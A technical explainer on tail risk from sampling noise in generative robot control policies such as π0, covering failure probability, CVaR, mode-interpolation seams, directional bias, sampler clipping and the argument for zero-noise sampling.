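# Tail risk from sampling randomness in generative robot control policies

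## How generative policies turn random noise into robot movement

A generative control policy is a robot controller that samples its movements from a learned probability distribution. At each decision, it starts with a vector of random numbers and, in a few computational steps, turns it into a short sequence of movements suited to the scene in front of the cameras. Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA both build robot models of this kind. Because the random numbers change, the same robot in the same scene can move differently on two attempts. The difference is usually harmless, but occasionally it may result in a collision instead of a clean grasp. The rare, worst outcomes form the tail of the distribution of outcomes, and tail risk from sampling randomness is the share of the risk of those outcomes that comes from the robot's random numbers.

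### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation (camera images, joint angles, perhaps a written instruction). The older form is regression, which *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a fixed map from observation to action, trained to minimise the squared distance to the demonstrated action. A network trained this way learns the average demonstrated action, which can be a bad one. If half the demonstrators steer a gripper past a post on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the post.

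A generative policy learns the whole distribution of demonstrated actions and samples from it, so it can go either left or right when the demonstrations include both. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, made this case for robots with a block-pushing task. From the same position, their policy could go around the block on either side, and it then kept to one side for the rest of the rollout (one complete run of the policy on a task). Pan and colleagues dispute that this ability explains why generative policies perform well, though nobody disputes that the policies sample.

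Both kinds of policy can output several movements at once. Small errors carry a robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors. To limit this buildup, *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) trained a network to predict a sequence of future joint positions, called an action chunk. The robot executes part of the chunk, observes its surroundings again and computes a new chunk.

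All this fits in one line:

a = G(o, z), with z ~ N(0, I)

Here o is the observation, a is the action chunk, and z is the initial noise, a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Once the weights are frozen, G is a deterministic function, so the same o and z always give the same a. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that different noise vectors can lead to the same action, so the behaviour varies less than the noise.

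### One decision, step by step

π0, built at Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), is a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning it takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. It samples these actions by flow matching.

During training, the program blends a demonstrated chunk a with a noise vector z to get x = (1 − τ)z + τa, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure action). The network receives only x, τ and the observation o, and is trained to predict a − z, the direction straight from the noise to the action. The same x can lie on the way to many different chunks, so the network learns an average direction at each point, which gives a velocity field v(x, τ, o). To sample, the program starts at x = z and follows the field from τ = 0 to τ = 1, which amounts to solving the differential equation dx/dτ = v(x, τ, o).

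A single decision of π0 then goes as follows:

1. The network encodes the observation once: two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles.
2. A random number generator draws a fresh z, with one number for every channel of each of 50 future actions.
3. The network computes the velocity at the current point, and the program moves a tenth of the way along it: x ← x + 0.1·v(x, τ, o). It takes ten of these Euler steps.
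4. The end point is a chunk of 50 actions. Robots that run at 50 actions per second execute the first 25, which takes half a second. The slower arms, at 20 per second, execute 16 in 0.8 seconds.
5. The program discards the rest, reads the cameras again and draws new noise.

The whole computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Executing the chunk takes longer and is open-loop, meaning that no camera image corrects the chunk while it runs. If a noise draw produces a bad chunk, the robot may carry out half a second of it or more before the policy can respond to the result.

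In the post example, let the action be a single number, +1 for right and −1 for left, with both equally common among the demonstrations. The ideal velocity field then has a closed form, v = (tanh(τx/(1 − τ)²) − x)/(1 − τ). Starting from noise z = 0.5, ten Euler steps give 0.45, 0.41, 0.37, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40, 0.53, 0.69, 0.84 and 1.00, so the robot passes on the right. Starting from z = −0.5 gives the mirror image, and the robot passes on the left. For the first four steps the sample drifts towards zero, the action that would take the robot into the post, because a point that is still mostly noise gives little indication of either side and the average direction is the best prediction. Only later does the field move the sample towards +1 or −1. In this toy case the sign of z determines the side. In a real policy, the boundaries between noise values that lead to different actions lie in a space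 of dozens to thousands of dimensions and shift with every observation.

### Where the randomness enters

Flow matching as π0 uses it draws random numbers once per decision, at the start. Diffusion, the older relative of flow matching, comes in two forms that differ on exactly this point. The original sampler, DDPM (short for denoising diffusion probabilistic model), removes noise from the sample in many small steps but also adds a little new noise at each one. In Chi and colleagues' notation the update is

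xᵏ⁻¹ = α(xᵏ − γ·ε(o, xᵏ, k) + fresh Gaussian noise),

where ε is the network's estimate of the noise still in the sample, and α and γ are constants that depend on the step k. They accordingly trace the variety of their policy's actions to two sources, the initial draw and the perturbations along the way. A policy with 28 noise dimensions and 100 such steps would consume about 2,800 random numbers for one decision.

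Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that a network trained in the same way also supports a deterministic sampler, DDIM, which runs 10 to 50 times faster. DDIM drops the added noise, so setting the starting vector z fixes the action for a given observation, as it does with a flow. Setting z in DDPM leaves most of the randomness in place. Chi and colleagues used DDIM with 10 steps in their hardware experiments to cut decision time to a tenth of a second, and Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, describe it as the standard choice.

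The size of z varies widely between policies. Patil and colleagues report that it contains 28 numbers (7 channels over 4 time steps) in a small policy that handles a can in simulation, and 1,600 (32 channels over 50 steps) in the public π0 checkpoint. World-action models, which generate a video prediction together with the actions, need noise for the video too. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) count 506,880 dimensions of video noise for one such model, Cosmos3-Edge. When they redrew one noise input and held the other fixed, new video noise changed the actions 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as new action noise did in the three models they tested. Fixing only the action noise in such a model would leave the larger source of variation random.

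The length of a Gaussian noise vector varies by about 13% in 28 dimensions but by only about 0.1% in 506,880. Nearly all draws for a large policy therefore have almost the same length. Bad draws differ from the rest in direction, so discarding unusually long vectors can't screen out dangerous noise.

Papers use the word "seed" for several sources of randomness. A sampling seed starts the generator that produces the noise draws, so it fixes the whole series z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, although the vectors in it still differ from one another. A training seed fixes the randomness of training, and a new one yields a different policy. Benchmarks also use episode seeds, which fix the task and the start state. Readers can easily confuse these when comparing results. For example, Liu and colleagues report 43.8 ± 3.7% success for a steering method on one simulated task and 43.6 ± 2.6% for a fine-tuned policy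 on another. The first margin is the spread over three training runs. The second is the spread over three evaluations of one policy, so only the second measures how much a fixed policy's success rate varies from one evaluation to the next.

### Failure probability and the tail

A rollout contains many decisions, and its outcome depends on everything that was random along the way. Write s₀ for the start state (where the objects lie, how the arm stands), z₁ to z_K for the noise at the K decisions, and ω for the randomness of the environment, such as sensor noise or a slipping object. The cost of the rollout is then

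C = h(s₀, z₁, …, z_K, ω).

The cost can be a graded quantity, such as peak contact force, or it can be 1 if a defined unsafe event occurs and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the chance that the event occurs when the start state, the noise and the environment all vary. The failure probability given a start state, p(s₀), is the chance that it occurs when the start state is fixed and only the noise and the environment vary. The average of p(s₀) over start states is p.

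Two robots can both have a p of 1% but fail for different reasons. One fails once in a hundred tries from every start, and the noise may account for all of its failures. The other always fails from one start in a hundred and never from the rest, so the noise has no effect on whether it fails.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report evidence in *SafeVLA-Bench* that intermediate values of p(s₀) are common in at least one case. They ran π0.5, a successor of π0, 1,600 times on simulated tabletop tasks. From these runs they built 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same start state. The start state can't explain the difference within a pair, so the noise draws are the obvious candidate.

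Failure probability ignores how bad a failure is. For graded costs the usual tail measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a stated worst fraction α of rollouts. If q(u) is the cost that a share u of rollouts stays at or below, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

To estimate CVaR at α = 10%, one can run the policy 100 times and average the ten largest costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 rollouts cost 0 and 10 cost 100. The mean is 10, within the budget of 25 for the paper's tasks, but the CVaR is 100, four times the budget. If the cost can only be 0 or 1, CVaR adds no information beyond the probability p of a cost of 1, since it equals p/α whenever p is below α. The choice of α also matters. At α = 10%, an accident that happens in one rollout in 1,000 makes up only a hundredth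 of the worst tenth, so the other rollouts in that tenth dilute its effect on CVaR.

Risk also accumulates within a rollout, because each decision uses a new random draw. If every decision has an independent chance q of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one in K decisions is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. With q at 1 in 10,000 and two decisions per second, the chance is about 1% over 50 seconds, or 100 decisions. Some of the tasks Black and colleagues used π0 for, such as folding laundry, take 5 to 20 minutes. At the same q and decision rate, the risk would be about 6% over 5 minutes and 21% over 20 minutes.

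Treating the decisions as independent is a simplification. Although the noise draws are independent, an early draw can bring the gripper close to a glass, where a much larger share of later draws may be dangerous. If q = 1 in 10,000 is the average chance of an unsafe action per decision over all rollouts, this dependence cannot raise the chance of at least one unsafe action in a rollout above K·q. It concentrates the same number of unsafe actions in fewer rollouts. The simple formula misleads when someone measures q in easy scenes and applies it to hard ones.

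### Task failure and unsafe events

The analysis above depends on what counts as a failure, and most robot learning studies define failure by something other than harm. Black and colleagues scored π0 on task progress, typically over ten trials per task. In the table-clearing test, the robot earned a point for each object that ended up in the right bin. This scale gives full marks to a robot that slams every plate into the bin, and zero to one that drops nothing but finishes nothing. Ten trials are also too few to find rare events, since a policy with a 1% chance of failure per trial would complete all ten without failing about nine times in ten.

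Fan and colleagues rescored rollouts on two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), against physical limits, including a contact force of 200 newtons, a 5 mm displacement of an object the robot had no reason to touch, and a 15° tilt of a carried object. All fifteen tabletop policies with more than 90% average success broke a limit in 18–28% of their rollouts. In the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful rollouts broke a limit. Conversely, 42% of the failed rollouts broke none. Task failure is therefore a poor proxy for unsafe events.

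These percentages are not accident rates. A nudge of 6 mm counts as a violation, the simulator computes contact forces only roughly, and on one kitchen task every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit. Rates in the wider literature are also hard to interpret because, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, a collision rate means little without its denominator and the threshold that separates a collision from benign contact. For example, the same robot could have a rate of 1 in 10,000 per decision and 1 in 100 per rollout.

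### Four views of what to do

Some engineers would remove the randomness, on the premise, given by Pan and colleagues, that a robot needs an action that works and gains little from a faithful sample of what the demonstrators might have done. Others keep the policy frozen and choose the noise. Patil and colleagues, for example, search for a "golden ticket", one constant noise vector that gives a higher average reward than fresh draws. A third group leaves the sampling alone and puts a safety filter or a certificate between each sampled action and the motors. Others would measure the failure rate first, because without it nobody can tell whether a remedy has reduced the tail risk.

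## How a rare noise draw becomes an unsafe action

The remedies that can work depend on how the noise causes harm. A single draw can produce an unsafe action chunk, or chunks that are each acceptable on their own can form an unsafe sequence.

### Actions between two safe routes

In the post example, where +1 means right and −1 means left, suppose any action between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the post. The action changes continuously with the noise z, so if z moves from a value that gives "left" to one that gives "right", the action must pass through every number in between, including those that hit the post. Some interval of noise values therefore leads to a collision. The normal distribution gives every interval a positive probability, so the robot will occasionally draw from this one.

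How often a noise draw produces an unsafe action depends on how steeply the action changes with the noise, z. Suppose the action changes by at most L = 100 units per unit of noise. To cross a forbidden zone 1 unit wide, z must change by at least 1/100 = 0.01. The normal density near zero is about 0.4, so an interval of that width there contains about 0.4% of draws. If 90% of the demonstrators pass on the right, the boundary between passing left and passing right moves to z = −1.28, where the density is lower, and the share of unsafe draws falls to about 0.18%. For that share to be one in a million with the boundary at zero, L would have to be about 400,000.

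One might hope that real policies escape this because their noise has many dimensions. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that they don't. Their theorem covers push-forward models, which turn Gaussian noise into samples through a deterministic function. Let p be the probability that the action lies in some set, here the left-hand actions. The probability that it falls outside the set but within a distance r of it is at least

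Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/L) − p,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.5, r = 1 and L = 100 this gives 0.4% again, for any number of dimensions. The proof rests on a known fact about the Gaussian distribution: of all the ways to cut off a given share of it, a flat cut has the smallest boundary. A network can't fold the noise space cleverly enough to do better.

The effect first appeared in image generators. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, trained a generator on three kinds of handwritten digit. They found that the noise space had three regions, and that the images a classifier could not assign with confidence came from the borders between them. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, extended the argument to robots, where an in-between sample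 may cause a collision or violate a joint limit rather than produce a malformed digit. They call the set of noise values that produce such samples a seam. Their bound adds a term for every route, so four equally likely routes, with the same gap and steepness as above, would put at least 0.64% of draws in the seam. In their experiments with flow matching and diffusion, the share of invalid actions could rise roughly in proportion to the number of routes.

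L = 100 is only an illustration, and sampling in several steps can make the map much steeper. In the toy policy with ten Euler steps, the slope at z = 0 is about 4,500, and about 1 draw in 10,000 ends between −0.5 and 0.5. Most of the steepness comes from the last two steps, which multiply small differences by 10.5 and 90. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) gives the general result that if the velocity field has bounded steepness, the obstruction still applies and the learned field becomes stiff near the end of sampling. Salmona and colleagues saw the benefit of repeated steps on data with two separate peaks. A variational autoencoder, which runs its network once per sample, put many samples between the peaks, while a diffusion model put few there.

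The toy policy uses the ideal velocity field, which a trained network only approximates. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) found that a trained diffusion network had learned a smoothed version of the true field and generated samples between the peaks of its training data. The same sampler generated none when it used the true field. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) likewise found that flow matching consistently overestimated the likelihood of outcomes between the peaks in a scientific prediction task. A real policy may therefore have a wider seam than the toy calculation suggests, though nobody can determine its width from the architecture.

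Samplers such as DDPM, which inject noise at each step, also have a seam. Soh and Lim treat the injected noise as part of one longer noise vector. The action is still a continuous function of that vector, so the same argument applies in the larger space. Screening starting vectors can't remove the seam in DDPM, because the starting vector alone doesn't determine the action.

The argument holds only if the forbidden actions completely separate the safe ones. If the robot can also stop short of the post or lift its arm over it, the safe actions may form one connected set, and a continuous policy can switch from the left route to the right one as the noise varies without producing a collision. A half-second chunk that ends before the post doesn't cause a collision either, since the robot then gets another draw. The argument also requires the policy to use both routes from the same observation.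 Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found few such cases in standard simulated benchmarks. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that generative and regression policies had similar behavioural diversity.

When a task allows several routes, a policy can take one that it was never shown. Patil and colleagues tested 300 constant noise vectors on a simulated task in which a robot must pass three rows of obstacles. A few produced a route that appeared in none of the demonstrations. That route was safe, but nothing in the training ensured that it would be.

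### A push in one direction

A bad draw can occur even when a scene allows only one sensible movement. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *ε̃*, found that a given noise vector tends to push the robot in the same direction whatever the scene. They traced this push to the noise's average across the time steps of the action chunk.

Their explanation treats the demonstrated chunks for one scene as Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, where Σ records how the movements at different time steps vary together. Take a single number a first, with mean μ and variance σ². During training the network receives x = (1 − τ)z + τa, which has variance c = (1 − τ)² + τ²σ², and it learns the average of a − z for each x. For Gaussian variables that average is a straight line in x:

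v = μ + (c′/2c)(x − τμ),

where c′ is the derivative of c with respect to τ. Let w = x − τμ be the distance from the mean path. Then dw/dτ = (c′/2c)·w, which means that w/√c stays constant during sampling. At the start c = 1 and w = z. At the end c = σ², so w = σz and the action is μ + σz. The same calculation along each independent direction of Σ gives the whole chunk:

a = μ + Σ^(1/2) z.

Lee and colleagues write this as y = μ + Σ^(1/2) ε. Now take one movement channel, such as the gripper's height, and average over the H time steps. The average departs from its expected value by

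b = g·z̄ + remainder, with g = (1/H)·1ᵀ Σ^(1/2) 1,

where z̄ is the average of the channel's H noise values and 1 is a column of ones. The remainder has mean zero and does not depend on z̄. The gain g is positive for every possible Σ, so a positive z̄ tends to raise the channel's average in every scene. The effect is strong when demonstrated movements are smooth, because Σ then passes on a constant offset and damps rapid fluctuations. In a π0.5 policy with ten time steps, the noise average made up 10% of the noise's energy but caused 62% of the variance that the noise produced in the actions.

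To test the formula, Lee and colleagues fed 64 noise samples to three VLAs under 120 conditions. For each noise sample, they averaged the push over the conditions and compared its direction with z̄'s across the channels. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, was 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Averaging over conditions raises the similarity by removing scatter, but without averaging it was still 0.88 to 0.96 across four pairs of model and dataset. Reversing the sign of the noise almost exactly reversed the push.

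In a chunk of 16 time steps, each channel's noise is 16 independent standard normal numbers, whose average has a standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25. That average is at least 1.0 from zero, or four standard deviations, in about 6 of 100,000 draws. With seven channels, at least one reaches this level in about one decision in 2,300, or about 4% of rollouts with 100 decisions. Lee and colleagues measured gains of 0.87 to 1.19 in uncorrected policies, so the chunk's average action would also shift by roughly 1.0. If the actions are small changes of position, the shift adds up over the executed steps.

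Under the Gaussian model, the policy is working as trained even when it makes such a draw. It reproduces the spread of the demonstrations, so with a draw four standard deviations out it commands a movement about four standard deviations from what the demonstrators usually did. The 50 demonstrations per task that Lee and colleagues collected for their real robot would almost certainly contain no such movement. Nobody has checked the formula that far out, either. With seven channels, 64 noise samples give 448 averages, and the expected number beyond four standard deviations is 0.03.

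The share of noise-induced deviation that comes from the constant part of the push also varies widely between policies. On LIBERO tasks, it was 77% in π0.5 and 29% in GR00T N1.7. In versions of GR00T N1.7 trained on two other datasets, it was only 4–5%. The derivation does not cover cases where the robot could go left or right, because the distribution of the chunk's average then has two peaks and is not Gaussian.

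Some evidence suggests that the push causes physical failures. In 50 trials on a real arm, an uncorrected π0.5 frequently moved downward and pressed into objects until the robot stopped. These failures disappeared when Lee and colleagues combined two corrections that reduce the directional bias. This supports their explanation, but five trials per task are too few to estimate how often the failures would return.

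### The length of the noise vector

Liu and colleagues varied the size of the Gaussian noise rather than its direction. They multiplied the noise by a factor c in four frozen policies (a small diffusion policy, π0 and two world-action models) and counted successes at 14 to 17 values of c, with at least 100 rollouts at each. All four policies failed once c moved far enough from 1, but the range they tolerated varied widely. Cosmos3-Edge failed outside 0.95 to 1.05, while DreamZero-14B kept its success rate from 0.1 to 1.2 and failed by 1.5. The experiment counted task failures and did not record how many were dangerous.

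Ordinary sampling effectively never produces noise whose length is outside the tolerated range of plus or minus 5%. The squared length of a noise vector is the sum of the squares of N standard normal numbers, and each square has mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean N and standard deviation √(2N), so the length varies by a fraction of about 1/√(2N). For Cosmos3-Edge's video noise, this fraction is the 0.1% mentioned earlier, so the edge of the tolerated range is 50 standard deviations from the typical length. Only a policy that draws few random numbers is likely to ever get noise of an unusual length. With 28 numbers, about 2 draws in 10,000 are more than 1.5 times the typical length.

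The length of the noise becomes a hazard when someone replaces the normal sampling. The average of two independent draws is only 71% as long as a normal draw. Adding an independent correction a third as long as the draw gives 105%, just past the limit for Cosmos3-Edge. A search that sets each number freely can change the length much more. One existing method for choosing noise, applied to Cosmos3-Edge, produced vectors at 0.003 times the typical length, and the robot never succeeded.

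A noise vector of typical length can still make the policy fail. Liu and colleagues also gave π0 noise that repeated the same pattern across the chunk, rescaled to exactly the typical length. Success fell from 29% to 4% on one task and from 71% to 24% on another. With random vectors of the same length but no repetition, success was 28.6% and 69%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise unlike any used in training. A more specific cause may be directional bias. If all 50 time steps share one value, the directional-bias formula gives z̄ a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.14, and a channel average of 1.0 or more in either direction goes from practically impossible to almost one draw in three.

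### Clipping inside the sampler

In the cases so far, the sampler worked correctly and the noise draw caused the failure. Diffusion samplers can also damage a sample during denoising. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (Clemente, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces one such fault to a common safeguard.

At each step, the sampler estimates the finished action from the current sample x and the network's noise estimate ε:

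estimate = clip[(x − √(1 − ᾱ)·ε) / √ᾱ].

Here ᾱ is the share of the signal present at that step, and "clip" moves any value outside the permitted range of −1 to 1 to the nearest limit. At the start of sampling ᾱ is almost zero, so the division magnifies errors. If ᾱ = 0.0001, an error of 0.05 in ε becomes an error of 5 in the estimate, far outside the range. Clipping keeps the values from growing out of control, but it leaves most of them at exactly −1 or 1. The network was trained on noisy versions of real actions, which mostly lie well inside the range, so the next intermediate sample is of a kind it never trained on. It therefore makes a larger error, which carries into the following step.

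Clemente and colleagues plotted the frequency of clipping against the final score for many combinations of task, step count and amount of injected noise. More clipping went with lower scores. This is a correlation, and the settings that changed the clipping may have affected the score in other ways. A more direct comparison used the same trained networks on four simulated robot-hand tasks, with 100 sampling steps and 100 seeds. Removing the noise that DDPM injects at each step changed the success rates as follows:

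| Task | Full injected noise | No injected noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer a nail | 68% | 99% |
| Move a ball | 69% | 95% |
| Turn a pen | 88% | 94% |
| Open a door | 87% | 100% |

This cut failures on the hammer task from 32% to 1% without any retraining. The noise added during sampling can evidently cause far more failures than the rare events discussed above. But removing it is not enough by itself, since DDIM, which adds none, succeeded in only 38–83% of runs on the same tasks with the same number of steps. Clemente and colleagues attribute this to DDIM's larger deterministic steps, which are unreliable early in sampling, when the samples are still unlike those in training.

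The clipping problem occurs in diffusion samplers of this design. The flow-matching procedure of π0, as described earlier, does not divide by a number close to zero. Its ten Euler steps introduce other errors, as in the toy policy's 1 draw in 10,000.

### Jumps between chunks

A new chunk normally starts from noise that is independent of the last draw. If the first draw pushes the gripper slightly to the left and the second pushes it slightly to the right, the command jumps where the two chunks meet, even though neither chunk is extreme.

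In the Gaussian model, jumps between chunks are much more common than equally large offsets. With 16 time steps and a gain of 1, each chunk's average has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the difference between two successive averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.25 = 0.35. A difference of 1.0 is 2.8 standard deviations out and occurs at about 0.5% of chunk boundaries per channel, over 70 times as often as an offset of 1.0 in a single chunk. Such a jump makes the motors accelerate sharply to close the gap if the commands are target positions, or changes the speed abruptly if they are velocities.

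Direct measurements of this effect are scarce. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) reports that, in a synthetic task with two crossing paths, ordinary flow matching reproduced both paths but moved jerkily along them. It also reports jerky motion when diffusion and flow policies steered a simulated arm around obstacles. The comparison does not separate jumps at the boundaries between chunks from roughness within a chunk, so it only weakly supports the calculation.

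Near a fork, successive draws can even send the robot toward different routes. Suppose the robot makes four decisions on its way to the post, and each moves it one unit to the left or right with equal probability. In 6 of the 16 sequences the moves cancel out, and the robot arrives directly in front of the post although every chunk headed for a safe side. A check on each chunk's direction would not detect the problem. In practice a policy often keeps to one side, as the block-pushing policy of Chi and colleagues did, probably because after a small move to the left the camera shows a view from which most demonstrators continued left. The danger is greatest when the robot executes so little of each chunk that the scene has hardly changed before the next draw.

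### Contact that cannot be undone

Drawing fresh noise for each decision also has a benefit, because the random pushes average out over many decisions and a policy can correct errors that show up in its observations. Clemente and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a robot can recover from its mistakes as long as they are not fatal.

Errors made during contact with objects are often hard to undo. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a noise draw shifts the arm during a stacking task and a cube falls. Even if every later draw is excellent, the policy now faces a scene with the cube on the table, perhaps in a position that no demonstration covered. If the object is a glass, it may break, and no later action can repair it. Soh and Lim's definition of a failed plan reflects this by counting a whole sequence as a failure if it contains one physically invalid action.

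For this kind of harm, the worst draw matters more than the average one. Over 100 decisions with seven channels, the robot draws 700 noise averages. In half of all rollouts, the largest of these is more than 3.3 standard deviations from zero, which is an offset of 0.82 for chunks of 16 steps. Most of these rollouts end well because the large offset occurs while the arm is moving through free space, and the next chunk corrects it. If the gripper is a few millimetres from a glass, the next chunk comes too late to correct the same offset. Whether a draw is dangerous therefore depends on the scene in which the robot uses it.

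## The view that the randomness should be removed

Pan and colleagues point out that a robot only has to find one action that works, whereas an image generator has to produce samples as varied as its training data. If half the demonstrators pick up a cup by the handle and half by the rim, a policy that always takes the handle is good enough. On this view, the noise doesn't help the robot and should be removed, because bad draws cause pushes, jumps and in-between actions.

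### Ways to get a single action

The simplest method sets the noise vector z to zero and runs the usual sampling steps, so the same observation always produces the same chunk. Another method is to draw many noise vectors, compute a chunk from each and execute the average chunk. A third is to execute the median, taken separately for each number in the chunk. If the demonstrated chunks for a scene follow a Gaussian distribution, all three methods give the same chunk, because the formula a = μ + Σ^(1/2) z gives μ when z is zero, and μ is also the average and the median.

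Pan and colleagues also propose a policy that never draws noise while the robot is running, the minimal iterative policy (MIP). It runs one network f twice. The first pass receives zeros and predicts a chunk a₀. The second pass receives 0.9·a₀ and predicts the chunk that the robot executes. Training minimises the sum of two squared errors,

‖f(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖f(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²,

where the last argument of f tells the network which pass it is in. Noise appears only in the second term, where it teaches the network to repair a slightly disturbed chunk. When the robot runs, the disturbance is whatever error the first pass made.

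The methods differ when the robot can go two ways. In the post example, +1 is right, −1 is left and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the post. Suppose 60% of the demonstrators go right. The average action is 0.2, which hits the post. MIP's first pass also predicts 0.2, so its second pass receives 0.18. During training, the inputs to that pass clustered around +0.9 and −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input of 0.18 is far more likely to belong to the right-hand cluster, so an ideal network would output almost exactly +1.

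| Method | Even split | 60% right, 40% left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of many draws | 0, hits the post | 0.2, hits the post |
| Zero noise | 0, hits the post | 1, passes on the right |
| Median | anything from −1 to 1 | 1, passes on the right |
| MIP with an ideal network | 0, hits the post | 1, passes on the right |

At an even split, the median is not unique because every action a between −1 and 1 has the same total distance, |a − 1| + |a + 1| = 2, to the two demonstrated actions. With zero noise and an even split, the robot hits the post every time, whereas the same toy policy with fresh draws hits it about once in 10,000. An exactly even split is rare, and a majority of 50.4% would be enough for the ideal MIP to miss the post. A trained network may do worse, because an input of 0.18 lies seven standard deviations from the nearer cluster and so resembles nothing in its training data.

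### Evidence that the draw adds little

Pan and colleagues compared flow matching with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both, whereas earlier comparisons had often used a more modern network for the generative policy. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as inserting a part.

They then took trained flow policies and changed only the noise. Push-T is a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, Kitchen is a series of household subtasks, and Tool-Hang requires a precise insertion. The scores were:

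| Noise | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average of 64 draws | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

If these policies had often chosen between two routes from the same observation, averaging would have sent the robot between them and the last row would be much lower. Pan and colleagues also sampled many actions from deliberately ambiguous states, such as one where the robot could pass a T-shaped block equally well on either side. Each time, the actions formed a single cluster. The researchers argue that camera images and joint angles have so many dimensions that a few hundred demonstrations almost never contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The network therefore learns to go left in some scenes and right in slightly different ones.

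To test whether variety in the human demonstrations explained flow matching's advantage on precise tasks, Pan and colleagues recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy run with zero noise, so that each observation had only one action. Flow matching still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, though the gap was smaller than with the human data (78% to 58%). They then tested parts of the method separately. Adding training noise to a one-pass policy gave the same results as regression, and using two passes without training noise gave worse results. Combining the two, in a method called MIP, matched flow matching. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, with π0 as the starting model, MIP succeeded in 82.2% of rollouts, flow matching in 81.6% and regression in 78.0%.

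The repeated passes seem to keep actions plausible when the robot has drifted into unfamiliar situations. In Push-T, a flow policy planned paths straight into the block when it used few steps and around the block when it used more. Pan and colleagues measured this effect by perturbing demonstrations and checking how much each predicted action differed from what experts did in nearby states, but they call its cause a mystery. *OGPO* (2026), on fine-tuning generative policies, adopts the idea and describes the average action as sufficient if refinement steps keep it close to expert behaviour. *From Noise to Intent* (2026) likewise attributes regression's drift on precise tasks to the lack of later passes to correct the first prediction.

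These experiments show that the robot can do without the random draw, but not that the draw does harm, because random noise scored as well as zero noise on all three tasks. Average scores rounded to the nearest percent could not reveal an accident that happens once in a thousand rollouts. The study is also limited to policies trained only on demonstrations.

### Where zero noise makes a large difference

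Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*. They train flow policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and learns from a reward. They use random noise during training so that the policy explores, then set the noise to zero after training, which they call zero-sampling.

One of their policies makes a simulated humanoid follow a dance of two and a half minutes while the simulator pushes it and varies the physics. Over 100 rollouts, the returns (total rewards) were:

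| Sampling steps | Random noise | Zero noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 34.7 ± 55.0 | 45.1 ± 27.4 |
| 50 | 38.4 ± 26.6 | 45.5 ± 23.2 |

If the margins are standard deviations across rollouts, the difference between the means at 5 steps is only about 1.7 standard errors. The change in spread is more striking, since zero noise halves it at 5 steps, although the two spreads are similar at 50. The combination of random starting points and coarse steps seems to cause the erratic results. This matters because Yi and colleagues use 5 steps on the physical robot to save time. A smaller spread probably means fewer disastrous rollouts, although a standard deviation alone can't show how the worst ones changed.

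The effect on manipulation was even larger. A policy for moving a can, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 10.00% of rollouts with random noise and 71.35% with zero noise. For a better policy on the same task, the rates were 64.36% and 96.11%.

Yi and colleagues describe their analysis as similar to that of Pan and colleagues, but Pan and colleagues found almost no difference between zero and random noise. Exploration during reinforcement learning could explain the humanoid's result, since that training is designed to keep the actions varied. It can't explain the gap on the can task, which existed before any reinforcement learning. Task difficulty isn't a good explanation either, because noise made no difference on Tool-Hang, which is harder.

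The most likely cause is the quality of the policies. Yi and colleagues used a small three-layer network to produce the actions, while Pan and colleagues used carefully tuned transformers and U-Nets, which are larger and more complex. A weak network may have learned a good action for the centre of the noise distribution and poor ones further out. The can results fit this explanation, since the better policy lost 32 points to the noise and the weaker one 61. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also found that success rates varied more for weaker models when the scenes stayed fixed and the noise changed.

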